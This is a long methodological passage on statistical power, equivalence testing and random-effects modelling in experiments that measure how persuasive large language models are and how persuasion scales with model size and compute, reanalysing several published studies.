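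The researchers planned for 90 percent power to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The standard deviation in a pilot study was 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 4, so that difference equals 0.21 points, or 5.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that lost this much would lose about a quarter of its persuasive effect. They called this a reasonable smallest effect of interest but wrote that they had "no scientific justification for this number".

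The formula gives about 930 people per group for this target. DiGiuseppe and Robison assumed that prior attitudes and other background variables would explain half the variation in answers, which halves the requirement, and their simulation suggested 500. In the finished study, the fitted model explained only 15.6 percent of the variation. One likely reason is that everyone had to agree at least moderately with the misconception to take part, so their prior attitudes varied too little to predict much.

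The standard error was 0.086 of a scale step, or 2.15 points on a 100-point scale, which gave about 70 percent power for the planned difference. The strong warning still clearly reduced persuasion, by 28 percent, or about 8.6 points. The same design would be poorly suited to comparing model sizes, since it would detect a difference of 2.9 points only about 27 percent of the time.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested whether extra training makes a model more persuasive. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it first on conspiracy texts, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments. Participants read texts on ten issues, written either by the model after one of these stages or by GPT-4. A control group read a neutral sentence on each issue.

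The power calculation for these five groups used an effect size called *f*, which is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. Dalmiere and colleagues set *f* at 0.16 and aimed for 95 percent power, which required 731 people, or about 146 per group. Of the people they recruited, 835 remained in the analysis.

That 95 percent is the chance of finding some difference among the five groups, but the hypotheses concerned particular pairs. The researchers derived *f* from an expected difference of 0.33 standard deviations between two groups, and with 146 people in each group, the power to detect that difference is about 80 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 240 per group. The expected difference also came from an earlier study of personalised arguments, whereas the new study personalised the texts of every model and varied the training,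 so there was no particular reason to expect the training stages to differ by the same amount.

Converting 0.33 standard deviations into points requires the length of the attitude scale, which the paper doesn't state. If it ran from 1 to 5, as the study's scale for political orientation did, the difference would be about 2 points. For single answers with a standard deviation of 30, it would be 10 points. The first figure is smaller because Dalmiere and colleagues subtracted each person's earlier answers and averaged over ten issues, which leaves much less variation between people. Power targets in standard deviations therefore can't be compared across designs until they are converted into points.

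### When a non-significant difference means "equal"

Training on persuasive arguments made the Llama model more persuasive than training on conspiracy texts alone. Adding the final training stage, which used pairs of arguments, changed little. The average attitude change was 0.185 units with it and 0.178 without it (*p* = 0.81). Dalmiere and colleagues write in the abstract that this stage "provided no additional benefit", but in the discussion they note that a non-significant difference doesn't establish equivalence.

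An *equivalence test* can support a claim that two models are practically equal. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level. One tests whether the difference is above the negative margin, and the other tests whether it is below the positive margin. If both tests are significant, the researcher can conclude that the models are equivalent within the margin. Checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer.

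For the final training stage, the published averages and standard deviations give a difference of 0.007 units, with a standard error of 0.027 and a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.038 to 0.051. The previous stage added 0.076 units, so the final stage could have added up to two-thirds as much or made the model less persuasive. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.025 units, a third of the previous gain, cannot rule out a gain or a loss larger than that margin.

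Two models can also be both significantly different and equivalent. In the conversation experiments, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The effect is reliably above zero but also reliably below one point, so personalised and generic conversations are equivalent for someone who regards differences under one point as unimportant.

A study planned to show equivalence usually needs slightly more people than one planned to show a difference of the same size. If two models are truly equal, the requirement for 80 percent power is

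n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)²σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the margin. The 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test, and 1.28 replaces 0.84 because both tests have to succeed. With a margin of one point, each group needs about 15,400 people at σ = 30, or 4,100 at σ = 15.5. If the true difference is half the margin, the requirement nearly triples.

In a scaling study, the equivalence margin has to be smaller than the gain the curve predicts between the two model sizes. If persuasion rises by 2.9 points with each tenfold increase in size, two models a factor of ten apart would still count as equivalent within a margin of 4 points. Showing equivalence within 1 point would rule out that rise.

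Claims that larger models add little depend on the same choice. In the preprint of the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues describe frontier models as "barely more persuasive" than models at least ten times smaller. "Barely" implies an upper limit on the difference, which the abstract doesn't give. The experiment assigned about 4,870 people to its two largest models and as many to the two models of around 70 billion parameters. Counting only variation between people, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between these groups extends about one point on either side of the estimate. An observed difference of half a point would rule out an advantage of more than 1.5 points. The log-linear curve predicts a 1.8-point advantage for the larger size, if the two commercial models have the assumed 300 billion parameters.

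## Why more participants cannot replace more messages and models

The sample sizes so far treat each model's messages as fixed, which is right for comparing how persuasive two particular sets of messages are. But readers of a scaling study want to know about the models, each of which could have written thousands of other messages. The messages are a sample, just as the participants are, and recruiting more participants does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling only thirty messages.

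### Words and messages as samples

Psychologists who study language met this problem first. Herbert Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) took up a point that Coleman had raised in 1964. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and times a group of readers on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. No two sets of 20 words are equally easy to read, so with enough readers, the difference between the two averages will be statistically significant even if nouns and verbs in general do not differ. The fallacy is to treat the 40 words as all the nouns and verbs there are. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that language researchers can rarely test everything, because words combine into sentences without limit.

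Statisticians call a factor *fixed* when a study includes every case that its conclusion covers, and *random* when the cases stand in for a larger set. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated language experiments and found that tests allowing for variation between participants but not between words could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. Communication researchers debated a similar problem with persuasive messages. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* defends a 1983 proposal by Jackson and Jacobs to test many messages at once and treat them as a random sample. The rival proposal was to run single-message studies and combine them later.

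Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) showed in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* that when many participants respond to the same sample of stimuli, adding participants usually raises power towards a maximum below 100 percent. With few stimuli, that maximum can be low. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give formulas for a range of designs in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. In one of their examples, two conditions differ by half a standard deviation and each uses its own stimuli. With eight stimuli in total that account for 30 percent of the variance, their formula gives a maximum power of about 20 percent. With 32 stimuli that account for 10 percent, the maximum is about 99 percent.

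Judd and colleagues write that many researchers assume enough participants will eventually give adequate power. They cite a meta-analysis of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 stimuli.

### How much messages, models and issues vary

The single-message experiment is large enough to show how much of the variation in persuasive effects comes from messages, models and issues. Hackenburg and colleagues first estimated the effect of each of the 720 messages against the control group, then fitted a meta-regression to divide the variation beyond sampling error among these three sources. The table gives these variance components as standard deviations, in percentage points.

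| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | Number in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 3.42 | 2.86 to 3.98 | 720 |
| Models, after allowing for size | 0.98 | 0.11 to 1.77 | 24 |
| Issues | 2.32 | 1.21 to 4.41 | 10 |

Messages vary most in their effects. When a typical model of average size writes about an average issue, its messages have an average effect of 5.77 points. If their effects are normally distributed, about two-thirds lie between 2.4 and 9.2 points, and about one message in twenty has no effect or moves readers away from the position it argues for. Models of the same size vary much less, typically differing by about a point from the effect expected for their size. With only 24 models, this estimate is imprecise, and its interval runs from almost zero to nearly 1.8 points.

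Every model wrote about the same ten issues, so an issue on which people are easy to persuade raises all the models' effects. This increase cancels out when one model is compared with another, but not in the average effect. With a standard deviation of 2.32 points between issues, using ten issues gives that average a margin of error of about ±1.4 points, even if everything else is known exactly. The published margin is ±1.7 points, so recruiting millions more people to read about the same ten issues would have made the average only slightly more precise.

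### The floor under a comparison

When two models each have *n* readers and *m* messages, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2σ²/*n* + 2τ²/*m*)

where σ is the standard deviation between people's answers and τ is the standard deviation between messages. More readers shrink the first term towards zero and leave the second unchanged. With τ = 3.42 and 30 messages per model, the second term alone gives a standard error of 3.42 × √(2/30), or 0.88 points. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times as large, about 2.5 points, and no number of participants can lower it. Using the ends of the confidence interval for τ instead gives a floor between 2.1 and 2.9 points.

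The next table shows how slowly a study approaches this floor. Its entries are calculations with σ = 30, not results from the paper. The last column gives the false-positive rate when two models are equally persuasive but the researcher treats each model's 30 messages as fixed.

| Readers per model | Detectable difference, counting people only | With 30 messages per model | With 240 messages per model | False positives if 30 messages count as fixed |
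|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 7% |
| 2,400 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 77% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 100% |

False positives become more common as the number of participants grows. Two sets of 30 messages almost never have exactly the same average effect, and a study with more participants is more likely to detect the difference. The researcher then reports a real difference between two sets of messages as a difference between two models.

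A tenfold difference in model size, which corresponds to 2.9 points on the log-linear curve, is just above the floor for 30 messages per model. Detecting it with that many messages takes about 6,100 readers per model, compared with 1,700 when only people vary. A doubling in size corresponds to 0.87 points, far below that floor. Detecting it takes about 240 messages per model even with unlimited readers, and with 480 messages per model it still takes about 37,000 readers per model.

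Whether to add readers or messages depends on how many people already read each message. Variance between readers (σ² = 900) and variance between messages (τ² = 11.7) contribute equally to the error at about 77 readers per message. The small models in the experiment had about 12 readers per message, so having too few readers was the larger problem for them. The largest models had about 81, so adding readers would have helped less than adding messages.

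These calculations assume that, apart from the issue's general effect, a model's three messages on one issue are no more alike than its messages on different issues. That may be optimistic, because a model might consistently argue well about foreign aid and badly about pensions. If such differences made up half of the message variance, the standard error with unlimited readers would rise from 0.88 to 1.25 points, and adding messages on the same ten issues would remove only part of that error.

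The experiment's pilot study could also reliably detect only large differences. Hackenburg and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-2-7B, three they had trained on different sets of instructions and Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Each wrote 30 messages, and 2,325 people took part. The researchers found no significant differences and concluded that the choice of training set had limited effect on persuasiveness. Even if none of the participants had been in a control group, the pilot could have reliably detected only differences of 5.5 points or more, about as large as the whole effect of an average model.

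### Claims about models and claims about size

Whether a model's peculiarities count as noise depends on the claim. Suppose a model persuades better than others of its size because its training data happened to contain a lot of good political argument. That advantage is relevant to someone choosing between that model and another, but it is noise when estimating how size affects persuasion, because the next model of the same size won't have it.

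In both the preprint and the journal article, Hackenburg and colleagues illustrate diminishing returns by noting that Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model about a fortieth of its assumed size. If the log-linear slope held exactly, Claude 3 Opus would be 4.7 points more persuasive. The table gives the probability of detecting that difference, assuming 2,400 readers for Claude 3 Opus, 350 for Qwen1.5-7B and 30 messages for each model.

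| Claim | Sources of noise | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| These two sets of messages differ | People | 1.72 | 79% |
| These two models differ | People and messages | 1.93 | 69% |
| Models of these two sizes differ | People, messages and models | 2.38 | 51% |

Tests of claims about size have the least power, and this comparison is an example. Even if persuasion rose with size exactly as the line predicts, comparing one model of each size would have 51 percent power, so it would miss the difference about half the time. That figure is uncertain because the experiment measured the variation between models imprecisely. At the ends of the confidence interval for that variation, power would be 32 or 68 percent. It would be lower still if the effect of size differed between issues.

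Even with unlimited messages and participants, each model would still differ from what its size predicts by about 0.98 points, so the standard error of the difference between two models would be 0.98 × √2, or 1.4 points. A comparison with one model per size could then reliably detect only differences of 3.9 points or more. Reliably detecting smaller differences requires more models.

The finding is weaker still because the researchers singled out Qwen1.5-7B after seeing the results. Suppose they compared Claude 3 Opus with five models of about seven billion parameters, and all five truly were 4.7 points less persuasive. Allowing for variation across people and messages, at least one of the five comparisons would be non-significant about three times in four, so a non-significant comparison picked from the five is little evidence about whether the line is right. However, Hackenburg and colleagues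 chose Claude 3 Opus as the reference because it had the higher estimated effect of their two frontier models, which made a significant difference slightly more likely.

None of this shows that Claude 3 Opus really was more persuasive. The experiment's main evidence on model size is the slope across all 24 models, which does not depend on this comparison.

### Seven models on two issues

In a conversation study, every participant has a new conversation, so adding participants also adds texts. The number of texts therefore doesn't put a separate limit on power. Judd and colleagues show that when each participant gets their own stimuli, power approaches 100 percent as participants are added. But a conversation study also samples issues, and if it samples very few, that can still limit power.

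*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Both experiments were about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges. The second experiment had 6,157 participants, and the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. The researchers measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so an effect of 16 points means 16 more people in every hundred, not a 16-point shift on an attitude scale.

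The table gives the effects of the most and least persuasive models in that experiment, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last column gives the difference between the two.

| Issue and side the chatbot took | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition, for | 31.4 (2.3) | 19.1 (2.2) | 12.3 |
| In-state tuition, against | 7.1 (2.3) | 4.9 (2.3) | 2.2 |
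| Minimum wage, for | 20.1 (3.9) | 13.3 (3.6) | 6.8 |
| Minimum wage, against | 16.2 (1.5) | 10.2 (1.6) | 6.0 |

Chen and colleagues report a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the minimum wage, and 5.1 points when they combine both issues and both sides. With the smaller error, we can estimate that, among people like these participants, a conversation with this model about the minimum wage moves between 14 and 20 people in a hundred to its side. We can't infer from that estimate how many people the model would move on gun control.

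The larger figure is for the model's average effect on issues and positions of which these four are a sample. That interval runs from 9 to 29 points. Almost all of its width comes from the differences between the four results, which have an estimated standard deviation of 10 points. Dividing 10 by √4 gives a standard error of 5 points, even without any variation between people, so ten times as many participants would have made almost no difference. The interval is probably still too narrow, because it uses a normal distribution with only four results. The usual correction widens it to between about 2 and 35 points.

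Chen and colleagues had preregistered a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that the model has one true effect everywhere and that the four results differ only by chance. That analysis gives an average of 17.8 points with a standard error of 1.1. They were right to change the method, because effects of 7 and 31 points with standard errors of 2.3 are hard to reconcile with a single true effect. They report that their results hold under either method.

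The random-effects method also works poorly when there are only two sides to sample. On in-state tuition, both of Claude's effects are clearly above zero, yet the combined interval runs from −4.5 to 43.1 points. This is because the method treats "for" and "against" as two draws from a large population of possible sides, when they are the only two. A plain average of the two effects gives the same estimate, 19.3 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

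On the minimum wage, the standard error is so small because the method estimated no variation between the two sides. But on the full five-point answer scale, the same conversations had clearly different effects for the two sides, 0.41 and 0.70 scale steps. Two results are too few to estimate a variance component.

### Comparing models on the same issues

The experiment can rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 even though their combined intervals overlap widely, because both models argued the same four positions and much of the variation disappears in the differences between them. The four differences in the table average 6.8 points. Their spread gives a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 5.9 if the two combined estimates were independent. The lead is only just significant, because it is 3.3 times its standard error and a test based on four values requires a ratio of 3.2 rather than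 1.96.

Claude's lead over GPT-5 is less certain. The same calculation puts it at 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2, and GPT-5 had the larger effect on two of the four positions when Chen and colleagues used the five-point scale. Their ranking of the models is therefore more reliable at its ends than in the middle.

The prompts in an experiment are also a sample. Half of the conversations used a plain request to persuade, and half told the model to rely on information. GPT-5 moved 20.4 people in a hundred with the plain prompt and 11.0 with the information prompt, a larger gap than that between the best and worst models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the information prompt did slightly better. If a study gives every model the same prompt, researchers can therefore mistake a model's response to that wording for its general persuasiveness. Adding participants makes the estimate more precise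 but does not correct this error.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive. Because this claim is about models in general, the peculiarities of each model count as noise. Seven models from four companies are a small sample. Grok 4, the least persuasive model in the second experiment, had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad expert-level exam.

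### When to treat messages or issues as fixed

Some methodologists think psychologists worry too much about sampling stimuli. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose stimuli to rule out other explanations for an effect, not to represent all the stimuli they might have used. Five to ten well-chosen stimuli can then be more than enough. He points out that methods papers on sampling tend to assume a random sample and pay little attention to how researchers pick stimuli. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the article behind his post, describes that choice as typically unsystematic and undocumented.

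He also wants researchers to look at each stimulus separately. In one study he reanalysed, people judged whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret in 20 scenarios. The average effect was highly significant, but nearly half the scenarios showed no effect. An average over issues can hide just as much variation. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that the average effect in the single-message experiment was fairly small on affirmative action and much larger on veterans' healthcare.

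His objection is reasonable for issues. The researchers picked the ten in the single-message experiment partly because people could be persuaded on them, and no formula can make them a random sample of American political issues. Treating them as fixed supports valid conclusions about those ten policies only. Treating them as random extends the conclusions, roughly, to other policies chosen in the same way.

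This objection is much weaker for messages. A language model generates text by drawing each word at random from a set of likely ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues left this randomness on. The messages from each model are therefore random draws, which is seldom true of stimuli in psychology. Researchers also can't hand-pick the best-matched messages from two models without changing what they are comparing.

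Matching does work for issues, because researchers can give every model the same ones. Schuurman (2011), summarising work by the psychologist Raaijmakers, notes that carefully matching items between conditions greatly reduces the bias from ignoring variation between items, so a test based on participants alone may be enough.

Treating stimuli as random also reduces power when they hardly vary. Forster and Dickinson found that the corrected tests were very conservative when items varied little, which is a reason to measure the variation before deciding whether to treat stimuli as random. In the single-message experiment, the lower end of the interval for variation between messages is 2.86 points, far from zero. A researcher who ignores that variation gains apparent precision but can't make any claim about the next message the model writes.

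## What sets the precision of a slope

A slope estimate uses every model in the experiment, so it can be precise even when no two neighbouring models differ significantly. In the invented log-linear curve from the table of shapes, five models, each ten times the size of the last, have true effects of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. If each estimated effect has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two neighbours has a standard error of 2.8 points, and a study would detect the true difference of 2 points only 11 percent of the time. The slope through all five models has a standard error of 0.63 points per tenfold increase in size, and the same study would detect it 89 percent of the time.

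### How errors average out along a line

The ordinary least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the estimates, in which a model counts for more the further it lies from the average position on the logarithmic axis:

slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / S, where S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the base-10 logarithm of a model's size, yᵢ is its estimated persuasive effect, and x̄ is the average of the logarithms. Each of the five invented models is ten times the size of the one before, so the values of xᵢ − x̄ are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Then S = 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, and the slope is (−2y₁ − y₂ + y₄ + 2y₅)/10.

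Suppose the estimates miss the line independently of each other, each by a typical distance s. The variance of the slope is then s² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is S/S², or 1/S, which gives

standard error of the slope = s/√S

For the five models this is 2/√10, or 0.63. The residual spread s includes everything that moves a model's estimate off the line: which people answered, which messages they read, and any peculiarity of the model unrelated to its size.

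An error in the control group's average does not affect the slope, because it shifts all five effects equally and the formula's weights (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2) add up to zero. A power law curve would change, because the error alters the ratios between effects.

The analysis still has to account for the control group shared by the estimates on each issue. In the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave their meta-regression the estimates' standard errors and the correlations between estimates on the same issue. Without the correlations, the software would treat the control group's error as independent noise in each estimate and overstate the uncertainty of the slope.

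### Size range and leverage

Doubling every distance on the logarithmic axis quadruples S and halves the standard error. Halving it by recruiting more people would require at least four times as many, and might be impossible, because extra people do not reduce the variation between messages and models.

The next table divides S among the 24 models in the single-message experiment. The model sizes come from the five families' public releases, matched to the number of models in each size bin. Their average is 37.9 billion parameters, the same as in the article.

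| Size (billions of parameters) | Models | Share of S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.41 | 3 | 39% |
| 0.5 to 4 | 6 | 14% |
| 6 to 14 | 9 | 2% |
| 34 to 72 | 4 | 17% |
| 300 (assumed) | 2 | 29% |

The average position on the logarithmic axis is about 6 billion parameters, so the nine models between 6 and 14 billion add almost no information about the slope. Five models at the ends supply two-thirds of S, an influence statisticians call *leverage*. If the same 24 models had been spaced evenly between 7 and 70 billion parameters, S would have been about 12 instead of 105, and the standard error three times as large.

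Leverage also makes the slope depend on anything unusual about the models at the ends of the size range. If developers' post-training made both commercial models one point more persuasive, the slope would rise by about 0.10 points per natural-log unit, or 8 percent. The slope also depends on the size assumed for these two models. If their effects lay exactly on the published line, assuming the rumoured 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 300 billion would lower the slope from 1.26 to between 1.0 and 1.1.

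Pythia-70M is at the other end, and participants were much more likely to attribute its messages to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' main result held when they excluded this model, when they adjusted for model family, and when they assumed larger sizes for the commercial models.

A wide range of model sizes improves the slope estimate only if one line fits the whole range. Some of the smallest models could not reliably write a coherent message on the right topic. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this ability, the slope shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. They caution that this does not prove coherence explains the advantage of larger models, because neither coherence nor size was randomly assigned. Still, because the small models have high leverage, the slope may reflect the change from incoherent to coherent text more than gains among models that already write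 competently.

### Splitting the uncertainty of the single-message slope

The published slope is 1.26 points per natural-log unit, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.87. Dividing the width of the interval by 3.92 gives a standard error of about 0.31.

The next table shows where this uncertainty comes from by rebuilding the standard error from the same experiment's variance components, adding one source at a time. The calculation uses a standard deviation of 30 points between people and gives more weight to models with more precise estimates, as a meta-regression does.

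| Sources of variation counted | Standard error per natural-log unit | Per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| People and messages | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| People, messages and models | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| People, messages, models and issues | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Published | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The rebuilt total is slightly too large, probably because it leaves out the adjustment for participants' party and ideology. An analyst who treated the 19,500 readers as the only source of random variation would report a standard error one third of the correct size.

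Variation between issues reduces the slope's precision the most. Every model argued the same ten positions, so differences in how persuadable people are on each issue cancel out. But the advantage of larger models also differs between issues, which adds uncertainty to the slope. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the slope's standard deviation across issues is 0.87. If the slopes are normally distributed, about two-thirds of issues have slopes between 0.4 and 2.1, and about 7 percent have negative ones.

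The overall slope is roughly the average of ten issue slopes, so the choice of issues contributes a standard error of 0.87/√10, or 0.275. The total standard error is 0.31, so the issues account for 78 percent of the variance (0.275²/0.31²). All other sources together contribute a standard error of about 0.15.

This split is approximate because ten issues are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The interval for the estimate of 0.87 runs from 0.52 to 1.56. At the lower end, the issues would account for little more than a quarter of the published variance. At the upper end, the issues alone would contribute 0.49, so the published interval for the slope would be much too narrow.

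Some of the variation in slopes across issues may only reflect how persuadable people are on each issue. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a doubling of model size might add 1 point on an issue with large effects and 0.5 points on one with small effects, which could be the same relative gain. Their estimates suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. Average effects vary across issues by about 40 percent of their mean (2.32/5.77), and slopes by about 69 percent (0.87/1.26). If slopes were proportional to average effects, the two percentages would match, and the correlation between slopes and average effects would be 1. The estimated correlation is 0.35, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.86.

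### What more issues would buy

The next table changes only the number of issues and keeps the numbers of participants and models fixed. It assumes that researchers choose the new issues in the same way as the original ten and that the other sources still contribute a standard error of 0.15.

| Issues | Standard error | 95% interval around 1.26 | Smallest slope detectable with 80% power (points per tenfold increase) |
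|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.45 to 2.07 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.65 to 1.87 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.84 to 1.68 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.93 to 1.59 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.15 | 0.97 to 1.55 | 0.9 |

The experiment could have covered thirty issues with the same 720 messages if each model had written one message per issue instead of three. That would have reduced the standard error by almost a third without adding participants. Recruiting unlimited participants for the original ten issues would have reduced it only from 0.32 to 0.30, by the same calculation as in the previous table.

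Someone interested only in these ten policies can treat them as fixed and use the standard error of 0.15, without needing to test more policies.

### Power and small-sample corrections

*The Power of Statistical Tests for Moderators in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges and Pigott, 2004) is psychologists' standard reference on power in meta-regression. A moderator is a characteristic that might explain why effects differ, such as model size. The calculation first adds each estimate's sampling variance to the variance between models of the same size. These totals and the models' positions on the size axis give the standard error of the slope. Dividing an assumed true slope by that standard error gives its distance from zero in standard errors, which determines how often the result would pass the threshold of 1.96.

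The single-message experiment was well suited to detecting the slope it found. Its standard error was about 0.7 points per tenfold increase, so a true slope of 2.9 points lies four standard errors from zero, and power is 98 percent. An experiment of the same design could easily miss a true slope of 1 point, for which power is only 29 percent.

These calculations treat the variation between models or issues as known, although the researcher must estimate it from the same few models and issues. Knapp and Hartung (2003) proposed a correction for meta-regression that rescales the standard error according to how widely the estimates scatter around the line, and replaces the normal distribution with a *t* distribution, which has wider tails. The threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to only 2.07 for a line through 24 independent estimates, but to 2.78 for a line through six.

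In the single-message experiment, the ten issues are the smaller sample. A simple adjustment treats the overall slope as an average of ten numbers, one per issue, which raises the critical value to 2.26. The interval widens to between 0.56 and 1.96 and the *p*-value rises from below 0.001 to about 0.003, but the slope remains clearly positive.

### The slope in the conversation experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues later estimated a slope for conversations, measuring model scale by training compute instead of parameters. They analysed 17 models that had no extra training for persuasion. The largest, Grok-3, was trained with about 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest, although the figures for commercial models are estimates from outside the companies, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI.

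The researchers estimated each model's effect against the control group in each study, which produced 22 estimates because some models appeared in more than one study. They then fitted a Bayesian meta-regression with the logarithm of compute as the predictor and a separate baseline for each study, so that an unusual control group in one study would not tilt the fitted line. The analysis produces a probability distribution for the slope, and the 95 percent interval covers the middle 95 percent of it. Because the method also averages over plausible amounts of variation between models, the interval already includes much of the widening that a small-sample correction would add.

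In the preregistered analysis of all the models, persuasion rose by 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute (interval 1.07 to 2.13). The slope was 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25) for only the open-weight models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same ordinary conversations. Replacing dropouts' missing answers with their earlier attitudes barely changed either slope.

The second slope is more precise, although it uses 12 estimates instead of 22. The standard deviation of its probability distribution, which serves as its standard error, is 0.21, compared with 0.27 for the slope across all the models. The other ten estimates come from models that their developers post-trained in different ways. Adding them widened the range of compute but increased the scatter around the line, and the scatter had the larger effect on precision.

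Both intervals look narrower than the one for single messages, partly because they leave out the uncertainty from slopes that differ between issues. The meta-regression has no term for these differences because it uses one average effect per model and study. The omission is unimportant for the two later studies, which drew on 697 issues. But 10 of the 12 estimates for uniformly tuned models come from the first round of conversations in the first study, which covered only 10 issues.

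If slopes varied between those issues by the same proportion as in the American experiment (69 percent), the choice of issues would add a standard error of about 0.40. The interval around 1.83 would then widen to roughly 0.9 to 2.7, which still excludes zero. Nobody has published how much slopes vary between issues for conversations, so the actual variation could be smaller.

### From compute to parameters

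The single-message slope is 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3. The conversation slopes are measured against compute, so comparing the two requires an assumption about how much training text larger models use. For the open-weight models, Hackenburg and colleagues list compute figures equal to six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. The next table converts the conversation slopes under three assumptions about the amount of text.

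| Training text as parameters grow tenfold | Increase in compute | Gain, all models | Gain, uniformly tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10 times | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Grows as it did among the tuned models in the first study | about 18 times | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Grows in step | 100 times | 3.2 | 3.7 |

If training text grows in proportion to parameters, the slope for all models becomes 3.2 points, close to the 2.9 for single messages. But the models tested did not follow that pattern. Qwen1.5-72B has 144 times the parameters of the smallest Qwen model but was trained on only a quarter more text, and the three Llama 3 models in the first study were trained on equal amounts. The middle row, calculated from the published figures for the ten tuned models, therefore describes that study better.

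Fitting the line to parameters instead of compute makes the comparison more direct, because it requires no conversion and no assumption about future training text. An unweighted fit to the 12 uniformly tuned estimates, with a separate baseline for each study, gives a slope of about 2.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with an interval from roughly 1.7 to 3.3. This also agrees with the single-message slope.

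Agreement between two uncertain slopes is weak evidence that they are equal. The difference between 2.9 and 2.5 has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the two experiments together could reliably detect only differences of about 2.2 points or more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversations could benefit more from scale than static messages do, but the slopes neither support nor rule this out. The conversation slope is clearly larger only if we assume that text grows in step, and even then it falls within the interval for single messages.

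It is also unclear whether compute is a better measure of scale than parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained with about four times the compute of Qwen1.5-7B, and nearly all of the difference came from training on more text. The conversation line predicts a 1.2-point advantage for Llama, but its estimated effect was 0.2 points lower, though the standard error of the difference is about 0.7. In the single-message experiment, the number of parameters predicted persuasiveness far better than the amount of training text did. If that holds generally, using extra compute to train on more text would increase persuasion less than the compute slope suggests.

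### Diminishing returns and reliable gains

The two studies found similar slopes but described them differently. The article on single messages reported "sharply diminishing returns", while the article on conversations reported a "reliable" return to scale. Both descriptions fit a log-linear curve, which always has diminishing returns on a linear axis. The gains are reliable in the sense that the interval for the slope excludes zero.

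The choice of comparison explains much of the difference in emphasis. Hackenburg and colleagues compared commercial models with much smaller open-weight ones, found little difference between them, and concluded that increasing model size by several orders of magnitude might not make single messages significantly more persuasive. The log-linear slope does not support this conclusion, because it predicts a gain of 5.8 points for a hundredfold increase in size, as much as the whole effect of an average model. The conclusion depends on a flatter curve they fitted to the same data, and on their finding that the commercial models already wrote coherent messages every time.

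In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether larger models persuade more and compared the gain from scale with gains from other methods. Their fitted line predicts that ten times the compute of current frontier models would add 1.59 points to an effect of 10.6, or 15 percent. That is less than half the 3.50-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, so the article presents scale as a real but secondary influence.

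Policymakers may see only one of these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in persuasiveness at around 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. It cites the conversation study, so the figure is evidently the 1.83 for uniformly tuned models, not the preregistered 1.59 for all models. That estimate is a sensible choice for describing the effect of compute when post-training stays the same, but it is less suitable for forecasting the next commercial model. Developers change post-training along with scale, and the study found no reliable slope among developer-tuned models.

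## Why several curve shapes fit the same models

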